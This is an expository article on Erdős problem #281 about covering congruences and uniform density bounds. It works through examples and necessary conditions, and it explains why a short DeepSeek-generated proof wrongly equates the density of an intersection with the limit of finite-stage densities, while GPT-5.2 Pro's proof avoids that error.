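# Erdős problem #281 and GPT-5.2 Pro's proof

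## What the problem asks

Erdős problem #281 is a question in number theory about how much of the number line can be covered by sets of equally spaced integers. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and the American mathematician Ronald Graham posed it in 1980, and it is number 281 in *Erdős Problems*, an online catalogue compiled by Thomas Bloom. Given an infinite list of divisors, someone picks a remainder for each divisor and deletes every integer that leaves that remainder when divided by it. For some lists, almost no integers remain, whatever remainders the person picks. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for any such list, there is a fixed number of deletions that removes nearly all the integers for every choice of remainders. In January 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof that the answer is yes.

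### Deleting one class for each modulus

If we delete the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 from the integers 1 to 30, eight integers remain: 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29. Doing the same from 31 to 60 leaves 31, 37, 41, 43, 47, 49, 53 and 59, which are the first eight plus 30. This pattern repeats every 30 integers, so in the long run 8/30 = 4/15 of the integers remain, or about 27 percent.

Each of these deletions removes a congruence class. The congruence class a (mod n) is the set of integers that leave the same remainder as a when divided by n, and n is called its modulus. For example, the class 2 (mod 5) contains 2, 7, 12 and so on, as well as −3 and −8. A class modulo n contains one of every n consecutive integers, so it makes up 1/n of the integers.

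The deleted classes need not be the multiples. If we delete the odd numbers, which are the class 1 (mod 2), along with 0 (mod 3) and 2 (mod 5), the numbers left up to 30 are 4, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20, 26 and 28. There are eight again. Because no two of 2, 3 and 5 have a common factor, the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that every combination of remainders modulo 2, 3 and 5 occurs exactly once among any 30 consecutive integers. Deleting one class for each modulus therefore leaves 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 combinations, whichever classes are deleted.

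When the moduli have common factors, the choice of classes affects how much is left. With the moduli 2 and 4, deleting the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 4 leaves all the odd numbers, because every multiple of 4 is also a multiple of 2. Deleting 0 (mod 2) and 1 (mod 4) leaves only the class 3 (mod 4), which has half the density of the odd numbers.

To state this in general, let n_1 < n_2 < n_3 < ... be an infinite list of moduli, all greater than 1. A residue choice a = (a_1, a_2, ...) consists of one congruence class a_i (mod n_i) for each modulus. Write U_k(a) for the set of integers that lie in none of the first k chosen classes. If the list begins 2, 3, 5 and a_1 = a_2 = a_3 = 0, then U_3(a) contains 1, 7, 11, 13 and the other numbers left after the first computation. Each further class can only remove integers, so the sets U_1(a), U_2(a), U_3(a), ... shrink or stay the same as k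 grows.

The "share" of the integers in a set means the set's density. This is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of the integers from 1 to N that are in the set, if that limit exists. In the first example, 266 of the integers up to 1,000 survive, a fraction of 0.266, and the fractions approach 4/15 = 0.2666...

The limit always exists for U_k(a) because the set is periodic. Let L be the least common multiple of n_1, ..., n_k. Since every n_i divides L, the integers x and x + L leave the same remainder on division by each n_i, so they lie in the same chosen classes. U_k(a) therefore repeats with period L. If it contains m integers in each period, then the number of its elements up to N differs from mN/L by at most m. This error vanishes after division by N, so the density is m/L. Adenwalla (2026), in *A Question of Erdős and Graham on Covering Systems*, gives the same argument for the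 integers that the classes cover, which form the complement of U_k(a). Let d_k(a) denote the density of U_k(a).

A few small cases show how far d_k(a) can depend on a when the moduli stay fixed:

| Moduli | Classes deleted, in order | Survivors in one period | Density left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 8 of 30 | 4/15 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 1, 0, 2 | 8 of 30 | 4/15 |
| 2, 4 | 0, 0 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |
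| 2, 4 | 0, 1 | 1 of 4 | 1/4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 of 12 | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 11 | 0 of 12 | 0 |

The last row removes every integer. It removes the even numbers first, then 3 and 9 as multiples of 3, then 1 and 5 as members of 1 (mod 4), then 7 as a member of 1 (mod 6), and finally 11. Removing the multiples of each of the same five moduli instead leaves a third of the integers.

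### The whole infinite list

The set U(a) consists of the integers that lie in none of the infinitely many chosen classes. It is the intersection of all the sets U_k(a). Infinitely many moduli need not have a common multiple, so the periodicity argument no longer applies, and U(a) may have no density.

The set of positive integers that begin with the digit 1 has no density. Exactly one in nine of the integers up to 999, 9,999, or any longer string of nines is in the set. Among the integers up to 1,999, 19,999, and so on, more than half are, and the fraction approaches 5/9 as the numbers get longer. The fraction of integers up to N that are in the set therefore keeps moving between 1/9 and about 5/9 as N grows. The upper density of a set is the largest value that these fractions keep coming arbitrarily close to (here 5/9), and the lower density is the smallest (here 1/9). Both exist for every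 set, and a set has a density exactly when they are equal.

An uncovered set can swing in the same way. A class with a huge modulus has very low density, so a long block of integers can be deleted one at a time, each with its own huge modulus, while the classes together still have low density. Pick a number N_1 and delete each integer from N_1 to 2N_1 − 1 with a separate modulus larger than 10N_1. These N_1 classes have a combined density below 1/10. Then pick a far larger N_2 and delete the integers from N_2 to 2N_2 − 1 with new moduli larger than 100N_2, which gives a combined density below 1/100, and continue in the same way with N_3, N_4 and so on. Fewer than half of the integers up to 2N_j − 1 survive, because the upper half of that range has been deleted. Below N_j, however, only the classes from earlier rounds have deleted anything. Their densities add up to less than 1/10 + 1/100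 + ... = 1/9, so if N_j is large enough, more than 8/9 of the integers below it survive. For this list and this choice, U(a) therefore has no density.

If a set's upper density is 0, its density is also 0, because the fractions are never negative. Proving that a set has density 0 therefore doesn't require a separate proof that the limit exists.

### The exact statement

Problem #281 concerns lists of moduli with the following property:

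> For every residue choice a, the set U(a) has density 0.

This is the hypothesis. The list of all primes satisfies it, for example, and the list of powers of 2 does not. The question is whether every list that satisfies the hypothesis also satisfies a second condition:

> For every ε > 0 there is a k such that d_k(a) < ε for every residue choice a.

Such a k is a uniform bound for ε. If the second condition holds, then for ε = 1/100 there is a number k, depending only on the list, such that the first k classes cover more than 99 percent of the integers, whichever classes are chosen.

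The second condition implies the first. Given a residue choice a and any ε > 0, let k be a uniform bound for ε. An integer that lies in none of the chosen classes lies in none of the first k, so U(a) is contained in U_k(a). The upper density of U(a) is therefore at most d_k(a), which is less than ε. Since ε was arbitrary, U(a) has upper density 0 and hence density 0. Erdős and Graham asked whether the converse holds.

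There are two gaps between the hypothesis and the conclusion. An intermediate statement separates them: for every residue choice a, the densities d_k(a) tend to 0 as k grows. Like the conclusion, this statement concerns finite stages, but it lets the number of classes needed depend on a.

Going from the third statement to the uniform bound changes the order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". Under the third statement, for every infinite residue choice a there is a k that brings d_k(a) below ε, and this k can depend on a. The uniform bound requires a single k that works for every choice of remainders. In general, the second kind of statement doesn't follow from the first. For example, for every whole number there is a larger one, but there is no whole number larger than all the others.

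For a fixed k, only the first k remainders affect d_k(a), and there are n_1 × n_2 × ... × n_k ways to choose them, so some choice leaves the largest density. The uniform bound means that these largest densities tend to 0. If they did not, there would be an ε > 0 and, for each k, a choice of remainders that leaves density at least ε after k classes. On the face of it, that choice could be different for every k, and then no single choice would contradict the hypothesis.

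The remaining gap, between the hypothesis and the third statement, comes from a limit. The hypothesis is about the density of the integers that infinitely many classes leave uncovered, while d_k(a) is the density that the first k classes leave. For a single choice of residues, these densities can differ greatly. Suppose the moduli are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the integers are listed in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, .... Let the first class contain 0 modulo 10, the second 1 modulo 100, the third −1 modulo 1,000, and so on through the list. Together the classes cover every integer, so U(a) is empty and its density is 0. But the first k classes cover less than 1/10 + 1/100 + ... = 1/9 of the integers, so d_k(a) stays above 8/9 for every k.

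The powers of 10 fail the hypothesis, so this example is not a counterexample. If a_i = 0 for every i, the classes delete only the multiples of 10 and leave nine tenths of the integers. The example does rule out any proof that considers one residue choice at a time. Even if U(a) has density 0 for a particular a, d_k(a) need not be small for that a, so a proof must also use what the hypothesis guarantees for other residue choices.

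### Where the question comes from

The problem appears in the chapter on covering congruences in Erdős and Graham's 128-page collection, *Old and New Problems and Results in Combinatorial Number Theory* (1980). In the introduction to a chapter they printed before the book, they wrote that some of the problems were only exercises, that others were perhaps hopeless, and that they could not always tell which was which. They recalled a lecture from the early 1920s in which David Hilbert predicted that nobody in the room would live to see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental (not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients). It was proved a few years later. Erdős and Graham hoped to be forgiven if a few of their own problems turned out to be "disappointingly simple".

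Covering congruences, or covering systems, are finite sets of congruence classes that together contain every integer, usually with all the moduli different. The last row of the table above is one, and Erdős calls it the simplest in *Some Problems in Number Theory*. He became interested in them in 1934, when the mathematician N. P. Romanoff wrote to him asking about odd numbers that are not the sum of a prime and a power of 2. Erdős used a covering system with the moduli 2, 3, 4, 8, 12 and 24 to build an infinite, equally spaced sequence of such numbers. The method attaches a prime to each class so that the prime divides n − 2^k whenever n is in the sequence and the exponent k is in the class. Since every exponent is in some class, n − 2^k is always divisible by a prime from a short fixed list. Erdős later called covering congruences "perhaps the most interesting new problem I raised (so far)"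 in *On Some Problems in Number Theory*. He pressed hardest on whether the smallest modulus can be as large as one likes, and in *A Survey of Problems in Combinatorial Number Theory* (1980) he offered 500 dollars for the answer, when the largest value known was 20. Robert Hough showed in 2015 that the smallest modulus never exceeds 10^16, as Balister, Bollobás and colleagues (2022) recount in *Erdős Covering Systems*. Later work lowered the limit to 616,000. Whether all the moduli can be odd was still open in May 2026, according to Adenwalla.

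Those questions require only one choice of classes that works, whereas in problem #281 every choice has to work, although it may miss a set of density 0. No finite list of moduli is enough. If every a_i is 0, the classes miss every integer that leaves remainder 1 on division by the least common multiple L of the moduli, so they miss at least 1/L of the integers.

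## Which lists of moduli satisfy the hypothesis

An infinite list satisfies the hypothesis of problem #281 only if its moduli don't grow too fast and don't share too many factors. The primes, the squares of the primes, the even numbers, and the products of two distinct primes illustrate this. A short calculation shows whether each of the first three lists satisfies the hypothesis. The products of two distinct primes satisfy it for a less obvious reason.

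### Moduli with no common factors

The opening example with 2, 3 and 5 extends to any number of primes. By the Chinese remainder theorem, deleting one class for the prime p always keeps a fraction 1 − 1/p of what the other primes leave. For every residue choice a,

> d_k(a) = (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/5) ... (1 − 1/p_k),

where p_k is the kth prime. After 2, 3, 5 and 7, the density is 8/35, or about 23 percent.

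The product of the factors 1 − 1/p tends to 0 because its reciprocal grows without limit. Each 1/(1 − 1/p) equals the geometric series 1 + 1/p + 1/p² + .... Multiplying these series for all primes up to y gives the sum of 1/n over every positive integer n with no prime factor above y, because each such n factors into primes in exactly one way. That sum includes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/y, which grows without limit as y increases. Since d_k(a) is the same for every choice of residues a, any k that brings it below ε for one choice does so for all, which gives the uniform bound.

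The decrease is slow. Franz Mertens showed in 1874 that the product over the primes up to y is close to 0.5615/log y, where log is the natural logarithm. This estimate reaches 0.1 when y is about 274. The product itself first drops below 1/10 at the prime 257, according to Noe (2004), *A091440*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). This is the 55th prime, so k = 55 is a uniform bound for ε = 0.1. According to OEIS's *A005579*, getting below 1/20 takes 7,398 primes, and below 1/30 takes 1,309,627. For 1/100, Mertens' estimate puts the last prime needed near 2.4 × 10^24.

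The same product formula holds for any pairwise coprime list, meaning one in which no two moduli share a factor greater than 1. Filaseta, Ford and colleagues (2007) write in *Sieving by large integers and covering systems of congruences* that there is "no mystery" about the uncovered density for such moduli. But the product need not tend to 0. For the squares of the primes, 4, 9, 25, 49 and so on, it is 768/1225, or about 0.627, after four moduli, and it never falls below 6/π², about 0.608. Setting every a_i to 0 deletes all multiples of these squares and leaves the squarefree integers, which have density 6/π², so this list fails the hypothesis.

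Some other residue choices for the same list cover every integer by using one modulus for each integer, as the powers of 10 did in the previous section. For the squares of the primes, the finite densities d_k(a) don't depend on a, but U(a) has density 6/π² for one choice of a and is empty for another.

The two lists differ in whether the reciprocals of their moduli have a finite sum. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ... over the primes is infinite, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/25 + ... is about 0.452. Since 1 − x is at most e^(−x), the product of the factors 1 − 1/n_i is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the reciprocals, so the product is 0 when S is infinite. If S is finite, the reciprocals from some point on add up to less than 1/2. The product of the corresponding factors is at least 1 minus that sum, so it stays above 1/2, and the finitely many earlier factors cannot make the whole product 0. *A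 note on Behrend sequences* (Ruzsa and Tenenbaum, 1996) gives the resulting criterion for the zero choice: the multiples of pairwise coprime moduli have density 1 exactly when the reciprocals have an infinite sum. A pairwise coprime list therefore either has a uniform bound for every ε or fails the hypothesis, so Erdős and Graham's question is easy to answer for all such lists.

### Moduli that share factors

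The reciprocals of the even numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, ... add up to half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite. Yet the zero choice leaves all the odd numbers, because every multiple of 4, 6, 8 and so on is already a multiple of 2.

With better remainders, the same moduli remove almost all the integers. Filaseta and colleagues describe a way to choose the remainders one at a time. Suppose that the integers still uncovered have density δ and the next modulus is n. These integers fall into n classes modulo n, so at least one class contains a subset of them with density at least δ/n. Removing that class leaves a density of at most (1 − 1/n)δ. For the even numbers, this leaves less than 6 percent of the integers after 100 moduli, and the density tends to 0 as this continues. The list fails the hypothesis only because the hypothesis requires density 0 for every choice of remainders.

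The products of two distinct primes begin 6, 10, 14, 15, 21, 22, 26. Although they share many factors, the zero choice removes every positive integer except 1 and the powers of primes, as Kasjan, Lemańczyk and Zuniga Alterman note in *Dynamics of B-free systems generated by Behrend sets. I* (2022), because every other positive integer is divisible by two distinct primes. The integers that remain have density 0.

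To find out how much is left at a finite stage, take all the products whose two primes are at most y. An integer avoids all their multiples if at most one of the primes up to y divides it. The integers divisible by none of these primes have density equal to the product of the factors 1 − 1/p, which we can call Q. For those divisible by p and by no other prime up to y, the factor 1 − 1/p changes to 1/p, which multiplies the density by 1/(p − 1). Adding the cases gives

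> uncovered density = Q × (1 + the sum of 1/(p − 1) over the primes p up to y).

For y = 5, Q is 4/15 and the bracket is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 11/4, so the density is 11/15. Counting directly gives the same density, because the moduli 6, 10 and 15 remove 6, 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 24 and 30 from the first 30 integers, which leaves 22. For y = 7, Q is 8/35 and the bracket is 35/12, so the density is 2/3.

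| Primes up to y | Density left by the primes themselves | Density left by their products in pairs (zero choice) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.267 | 0.733 |
| 7 | 0.229 | 0.667 |
| 100 | 0.120 | 0.430 |
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 0.322 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.041 | 0.189 |

The right-hand column also tends to 0. Let S be the sum of 1/p over the primes up to y. Then Q is at most e^(−S). Since 1/(p − 1) equals 1/p + 1/(p(p − 1)), and the terms 1/(p(p − 1)) add up to less than 1 over all primes, the bracket is at most S + 2. So the uncovered density is at most (S + 2)e^(−S), which tends to 0 because S grows without limit. For any given y, the first k moduli include all the products once k is large enough. Extra moduli can only lower the density, so d_k(a) tends to 0 for the zero choice. The convergence is very slow. By Mertens' estimates, the density falls to 0.1 only when y is about 2 × 10^13, compared with 257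 when the moduli are the primes themselves.

For this list, unlike for the primes, the density depends on the remainders. The classes 0 (mod 6), 1 (mod 10) and 2 (mod 15) don't overlap, so they remove 10 of every 30 integers, while the classes with remainder 0 remove only 8. A theorem of C. A. Rogers, proved in a later section, shows that no choice of remainders removes a smaller proportion of the integers than taking them all to be 0. The list therefore has a uniform bound for every ε and satisfies the hypothesis.

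If a list contains a pairwise coprime sublist whose reciprocals have an infinite sum, that sublist alone covers nearly all the integers at some finite stage, whatever remainders we pick. The products of two distinct primes contain no such sublist. If we write each member of a pairwise coprime sublist as pq with p < q, then no two members share the same p, and 1/(pq) is less than 1/p². The reciprocals therefore add up to less than 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/25 + ..., or about 0.452. Whatever remainders we pick, a pairwise coprime sublist covers less than 46 percent of the integers at every finite stage, while the full list eventually covers more than 99 percent. Lists like this make problem #281 nontrivial, because the covering needs moduli with common factors, and the overlaps between their residue classes depend on the remainders.

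The same thing happens when the moduli are the integers with exactly r prime factors, counting repeated factors, for any fixed r. The zero choice leaves only integers with fewer than r prime factors, and Kasjan and colleagues point out that these have density 0.

### Two necessary conditions

If a list of moduli satisfies the hypothesis, then the sum of their reciprocals is infinite and the list contains infinitely many pairwise coprime members. Both conditions follow from applying the hypothesis with every residue equal to 0.

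The proof of the condition on reciprocals needs a lower bound on what the zero choice leaves. With 0 standing for the zero choice, the bound is

> d_k(0) ≥ (1 − 1/n_1)(1 − 1/n_2) ... (1 − 1/n_k).

This is the Heilbronn–Rohrbach inequality, which Hans Heilbronn and Hans Rohrbach proved independently in 1937 (Leonetti and Sanna, 2018, *A note on primes in certain residue classes*). Heilbronn (1937), in *On an inequality in the elementary theory of numbers*, started from the exact inclusion–exclusion formula, which subtracts the reciprocals of the moduli from 1, adds back the reciprocals of the least common multiples of pairs, subtracts those of triples, and so on. For 6, 10 and 15 this gives 1 − 1/6 − 1/10 − 1/15 + 3/30 − 1/30 = 11/15, or about 0.733, while the product on the right of the inequality is 0.7.

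A short proof of the inequality adds one modulus at a time. At stage k, the zero choice newly removes the multiples of n_k that are not multiples of any earlier modulus. Each such integer has the form n_k × y. If an earlier modulus divided y, it would also divide n_k × y, so y must lie in U_{k−1}(0). The possible values of y therefore have density at most d_{k−1}(0). Multiplying them by n_k divides their density by n_k, so the integers removed at this stage have density at most d_{k−1}(0)/n_k. What remains has density at least (1 − 1/n_k)d_{k−1}(0). Applying this bound to each modulus in turn gives the inequality.

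Now suppose that the reciprocals of a list have a finite sum. Then the product of all the factors 1 − 1/n_i is a positive number c, as the argument for coprime lists showed, and d_k(0) is at least c for every k. It remains to show that U(0), the set left by all the moduli together, has positive lower density. Choose K so large that the reciprocals after the Kth add up to less than c/2. At most N/n of the integers from 1 to N are multiples of n, so the moduli after the Kth remove fewer than cN/2 of these integers. The fraction left by the first K moduli tends to d_K(0) as N grows, and d_K(0) is at least c. The lower density of U(0) is therefore at least c/2, and the list fails the hypothesis.

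This step would not work for an arbitrary choice of residues. The number of integers up to N in a class modulo n can exceed N/n by almost 1, and with infinitely many moduli these excesses can add up until the classes cover every integer. This is how classes modulo the powers of 10 covered all the integers even though the sum of the moduli's reciprocals is small.

The condition on coprime members has a shorter proof. Suppose we go through the list in order and select each modulus that has no common factor with those already selected. If we select only finitely many, let P be their product. Every modulus on the list then shares a prime factor with P, since otherwise we would have selected it. An integer that shares no prime factor with P therefore cannot be a multiple of any modulus on the list, so the zero choice never removes it. The density of these integers is the product of 1 − 1/p over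 the primes p that divide P, which is positive, so the hypothesis fails. For example, if the list consists of the even numbers, we select only 2, and the zero choice leaves the odd numbers.

Sandro Bettin proves a stronger form of this condition in an appendix to Browning and Verzobio's *Strong divisibility sequences and sieve methods* (2024). If the zero choice leaves density 0, the list contains infinitely many finite blocks such that moduli from different blocks are coprime, and the integers divisible by no modulus in the jth block have density less than 1/(j + 1). For the products of two distinct primes, we can cut the primes into long consecutive stretches and form each block from the products within one stretch, leaving out products that mix primes from different stretches. Bettin notes that the whole list cannot be divided into several mutually coprime parts, because 2p shares the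 factor 2 with 6 and the factor p with pq, so 6 and pq would have to be in the same part.

The two necessary conditions are not sufficient, even together. The reciprocals of the even numbers have an infinite sum, and the squares of the primes are pairwise coprime, but both lists fail. Merging them gives a list that satisfies both conditions and still fails, because its zero choice leaves the odd squarefree integers, which have density 4/π², or about 0.405. An inequality that Felix Behrend proved in 1948 shows that merging two failing lists never gives one that satisfies the hypothesis. If the zero choice leaves density α for one list and β for another, it leaves at least αβ for the merged list (when a density doesn't exist, the upper density takes its place).

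In the merged list, most moduli are redundant for the zero choice, since every multiple of another even number is already a multiple of 2. Discarding redundant moduli still doesn't make the two conditions sufficient. Ruzsa and Tenenbaum construct a counterexample in which no modulus divides another. They take stretches of primes I_1, I_2, ... and J_1, J_2, ..., such that the reciprocals of the primes in I_k add up to about k² and those in J_k to about 1/k². The list consists of the products pq with p in I_k and q in J_k for the same k. Each k contributes about k² × 1/k² = 1 to the sum of the reciprocals, so that sum is infinite, and taking a suitable product for each k gives infinitely many pairwise coprime moduli. But every modulus is a multiple of some q from the stretches J_k, and the reciprocals of all these q have a finite sum. The integers divisible by none of these q therefore have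 positive density, and the zero choice removes none of them.

Number theorists call a list a Behrend sequence if the multiples of its members have density 1. This is the hypothesis of problem #281 restricted to the choice where every residue is 0. Ruzsa and Tenenbaum describe the search for general criteria for this property as "very difficult, if not hopeless", and Kasjan and colleagues quote a similar remark that Erdős made in 1979. So a proof for problem #281 can't rely on a usable description of all the lists that satisfy its hypothesis.

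Ruzsa and Tenenbaum find an exact criterion for lists made up only of products of two primes. From it they recover a 1959 theorem of Erdős about keeping only the products whose primes are close together. The list of all products pq with p < q ≤ p² is still a Behrend sequence. If the range is narrowed to p < q ≤ 2p, the reciprocals have a finite sum and the zero choice leaves a positive share of the integers uncovered.

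## A short argument that fails

In January 2026, readers of the technology forum Hacker News were discussing GPT-5.2 Pro's proof when one of them, sequin, posted a much shorter argument for the same result. Sequin had given the same prompt to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which answered much faster than GPT-5.2 Pro, whose answer had taken 41 minutes. In the notation used here, the argument runs as follows:

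1. Suppose that some ε > 0 has no uniform bound. Then for every k, some choice of the first k remainders leaves density at least ε.
2. By compactness, there is a single infinite residue choice a with d_k(a) ≥ ε for every k.
3. The sets U_k(a) are periodic and shrink as k grows, so their intersection U(a) has density equal to the limit of d_k(a), which is at least ε.
4. The hypothesis gives U(a) density 0, which is a contradiction.

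Many people seeing the problem for the first time would try a similar argument. The compactness step is sound, but the claim about the density of U(a) is false.

### Finding one choice that is bad at every stage

The possible remainders form a tree. The root has n_1 branches, one for each remainder modulo n_1. Each of these splits into n_2 branches, one for each remainder modulo n_2, and so on. A point at level k stands for a choice of the first k remainders, and an infinite path down from the root is a complete residue choice a.

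We keep only the points whose remainders leave a set of integers of density at least ε. For example, if the list begins 2, 4 and ε is 1/3, both points at level 1 stay, because deleting one class modulo 2 leaves half of the integers. Of the eight points at level 2, only (0, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (1, 3) stay. For these four, the class modulo 4 lies inside the class already deleted, so half of the integers remain. The other four leave only a quarter of the integers, so we drop them.

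The kept points still form a tree. The point above any kept point uses one fewer class, so it leaves at least as much uncovered and is also kept. If there is no uniform bound for ε, every level has a kept point, so the tree is infinite.

An infinite tree of this kind contains an infinite path. The root has infinitely many kept points below it but only finitely many branches, so at least one branch leads to infinitely many of them. The next point on that branch therefore also has infinitely many kept points below it, and the same step can be repeated indefinitely. The remainders along the resulting path form a residue choice a with d_k(a) ≥ ε for every k. The general statement about trees is Kőnig's lemma, which Dénes Kőnig published in 1927.

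The lemma applies only if each point has finitely many branches. If a root has infinitely many branches, of lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on, the tree has points at every level but no infinite path. Here the number of branches at each point is finite, because a modulus n has only n remainders.

The DeepSeek output expresses the same idea in topological terms. For each k, the residue choices with d_k(a) ≥ ε form a closed set, because d_k(a) depends only on the first k remainders. Each of these sets contains the next, and none is empty. The space of all residue choices is compact, so the sets have a common member.

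This argument doesn't use the hypothesis of problem #281, so it works for every list of moduli. It also closes one of the two gaps described earlier. If d_k(a) tends to 0 for each residue choice a separately, then d_k(a) cannot stay at or above ε for every k, whatever the choice of a, so there must be a uniform bound. The remaining step is to show that the hypothesis makes d_k(a) tend to 0 for each a.

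### The density of what is left

The third step of the DeepSeek output addresses this remaining gap in one sentence. Half of that sentence is nearly right, because the upper density of U(a) is at most d_k(a) for every k, as shown earlier, and therefore at most the limit of these values. But the contradiction needs the reverse inequality, which does not hold in general.

To see this, take the moduli 4, 16, 64, 256 and so on, with the remainders 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. This is the construction that covered the integers with powers of 10 earlier, and with powers of 4 the densities are easy to follow exactly. Each modulus divides the next, so two of the classes overlap only if the later one lies entirely inside the earlier one. The first seven classes don't overlap at all, since no two of the integers from −3 to 3 leave the same remainder modulo 4 and belong to a pair that includes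 0, and their differences are too small to be multiples of 16. Each class therefore removes its full density:

> d_1(a) = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4
> d_2(a) = 3/4 − 1/16 = 11/16
> d_3(a) = 11/16 − 1/64 = 43/64
> d_4(a) = 43/64 − 1/256 = 171/256
> d_5(a) = 171/256 − 1/1,024 = 683/1,024

The eighth class, 4 (mod 65,536), removes nothing new because it contains only multiples of 4, which have already been removed. Such overlaps leave more integers uncovered. Even with no overlaps, the first k classes would remove less than 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3 of the integers, so d_k(a) stays above 2/3 for every k.

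Yet the whole list removes every integer. The first class removes 0. For each positive integer m, the remainder chosen is m at stage 2m and −m at stage 2m + 1, so each is removed by that stage at the latest. U(a) is therefore empty and has density 0.

Counting the survivors among the first few positive integers shows how both facts can hold:

| Classes deleted | Fraction left up to 10 | Up to 100 | Up to 1,000 | Density d_k(a) |
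|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.7500 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.672 | 0.6719 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.666 | 0.6667 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.662 | 0.6667 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.602 | 0.6667 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6667 |

For any fixed N, the fraction of integers left up to N reaches 0 once enough classes are deleted, but for any fixed number of classes, the fraction tends to a density above 2/3 as N grows. To find the density of U(a), we delete all the classes and then let N grow, while the limit of d_k(a) takes these two limits in the opposite order. The DeepSeek output treats the two results as equal. The mathematician Terence Tao called this kind of mistake the main pitfall in the problem.

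The step fails even for a larger ε. With powers of 102 in place of powers of 4, the same remainders still remove every integer, but the reciprocals of the moduli add up to only 1/101, so more than 99 percent of the integers remain at every finite stage.

### Why density behaves this way

If finitely many congruence classes cover the integers, their densities must add up to at least 1, so the reciprocals of their moduli must too. *Covering systems with the sum of the reciprocals of the moduli* (2024) starts from this fact. Classes modulo the powers of 4 can cover every integer even though the reciprocals add up to only 1/3, which is possible only because the list of moduli is infinite.

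Lengths and probabilities don't have this problem, because they are countably additive. If we split a set into a finite or infinite sequence of separate pieces, the measures of the pieces add up to the measure of the whole. So when sets of finite measure shrink, their measures tend to the measure of their intersection. The limit step in the DeepSeek output would be correct if density were countably additive too, but it isn't, since each single integer has density 0 and all the integers together have density 1.

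Redefining density on the integers can't fix this. Suppose a countably additive measure gave every class modulo n the measure 1/n. Each integer m lies in the class m (mod n), so the set {m} would have measure at most 1/n for every n, and hence measure 0. By countable additivity, the set of all integers would then have measure 0 instead of 1. *On the notions of upper and lower density* (2015) cites a stronger result, that no countably additive probability measure on the positive integers can even give the multiples of k measure 1/k for every positive integer k.

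The reason is again that single integers would have measure 0. No prime larger than m divides m, so for any y, m belongs to the set of integers with no prime factor between m and y. The measure of that set would be the product of 1 − 1/p over the primes p in that range, which tends to 0 as y grows, just as it did for the list of all primes.

Other readers of the DeepSeek output found the error too. Davidzheng suggested deleting, for each n, the integers whose remainder modulo 6^n is less than 2^n. Each step deletes 1/3^n of the integers, and 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + ... = 1/2, so more than half remain at every finite stage. But every positive integer is less than 2^n for large enough n, and is then its own remainder modulo 6^n, so it is deleted. Paracompact agreed, adding that the problem would be a "fairly trivial exercise in diagonalization" if the limit step were valid.

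Davidzheng's example doesn't quite fit the setting of problem #281, because it deletes 2^n classes for the modulus 6^n instead of one. The final set also contains integers such as −1, whose remainder modulo 6^n is always 6^n − 1, although Davidzheng thought the set was empty. The example still refutes the general claim about shrinking periodic sets, because density as defined here counts only positive integers. The powers of 4 refute the claim with one class per modulus, and they leave no negative integers either.

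### What a correct proof must supply

Like the powers of 10, the powers of 4 fail the hypothesis, because choosing residue 0 for every modulus leaves three quarters of the integers uncovered. They are therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, but they do refute an inference that the DeepSeek output makes without using the hypothesis. The output uses the hypothesis only afterwards, to contradict the density it has assigned to U(a).

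For a list that satisfies the hypothesis, the density of U(a) equals the limit of d_k(a), since both are 0. But we know this only from the theorem. The hypothesis gives U(a) density 0, so assuming that the two are equal amounts to assuming that d_k(a) tends to 0, which is what was left to prove.

A correct proof can still begin with the residue choice a that compactness provides. It then has to use the bound d_k(a) ≥ ε, which holds for every k, to find a residue choice b, possibly different from a, such that U(b) has positive upper density. Such a b contradicts the hypothesis, which covers every residue choice. This is true even if U(b) has no density or U(a) is empty.

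For the powers of 4, we can take b to be the zero choice. Rogers' theorem makes this a natural candidate for any list, because if d_k(a) ≥ ε for every k, then d_k(0) ≥ ε for every k. But this covers only finite stages, so a proof that takes this route needs a separate argument that U(0) has positive upper density. *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings* (Kucheriaviy, 2026) extends Rogers' theorem to some other number systems.

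GPT-5.2 Pro's proof instead finds b by shifting the classes in a. Adding the same integer t to every remainder would not be enough, because this moves every uncovered integer by t, so if U(a) is empty, the new uncovered set is empty too. The amounts added to the remainders must be consistent with one another but need not all come from a single integer.

Sequin also gave the DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 Pro arguments to Anthropic's Claude Opus and reported that it "confirmed their equivalence". Both arguments use compactness to get a uniform bound, but they are not equivalent, because only GPT-5.2 Pro's proof has a valid way to get from the hypothesis to the finite densities. The DeepSeek argument, applied to the powers of 4 with the remainders 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, implies that the empty set has density at least 2/3. GPT-5.2 Pro's method implies that some other choice of remainders leaves a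 set of positive density, which is true.

Another commenter, amluto, who didn't know the field, found the DeepSeek version "somewhat comprehensible" but couldn't follow GPT-5.2 Pro's at all. The DeepSeek version is easier to read partly because its false sentence about limits replaces the hardest part of the proof, where GPT-5.2 Pro uses ergodic theory, the study of how often a moving point visits a given set in the long run.

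## The profinite integers and how they measure uncovered sets

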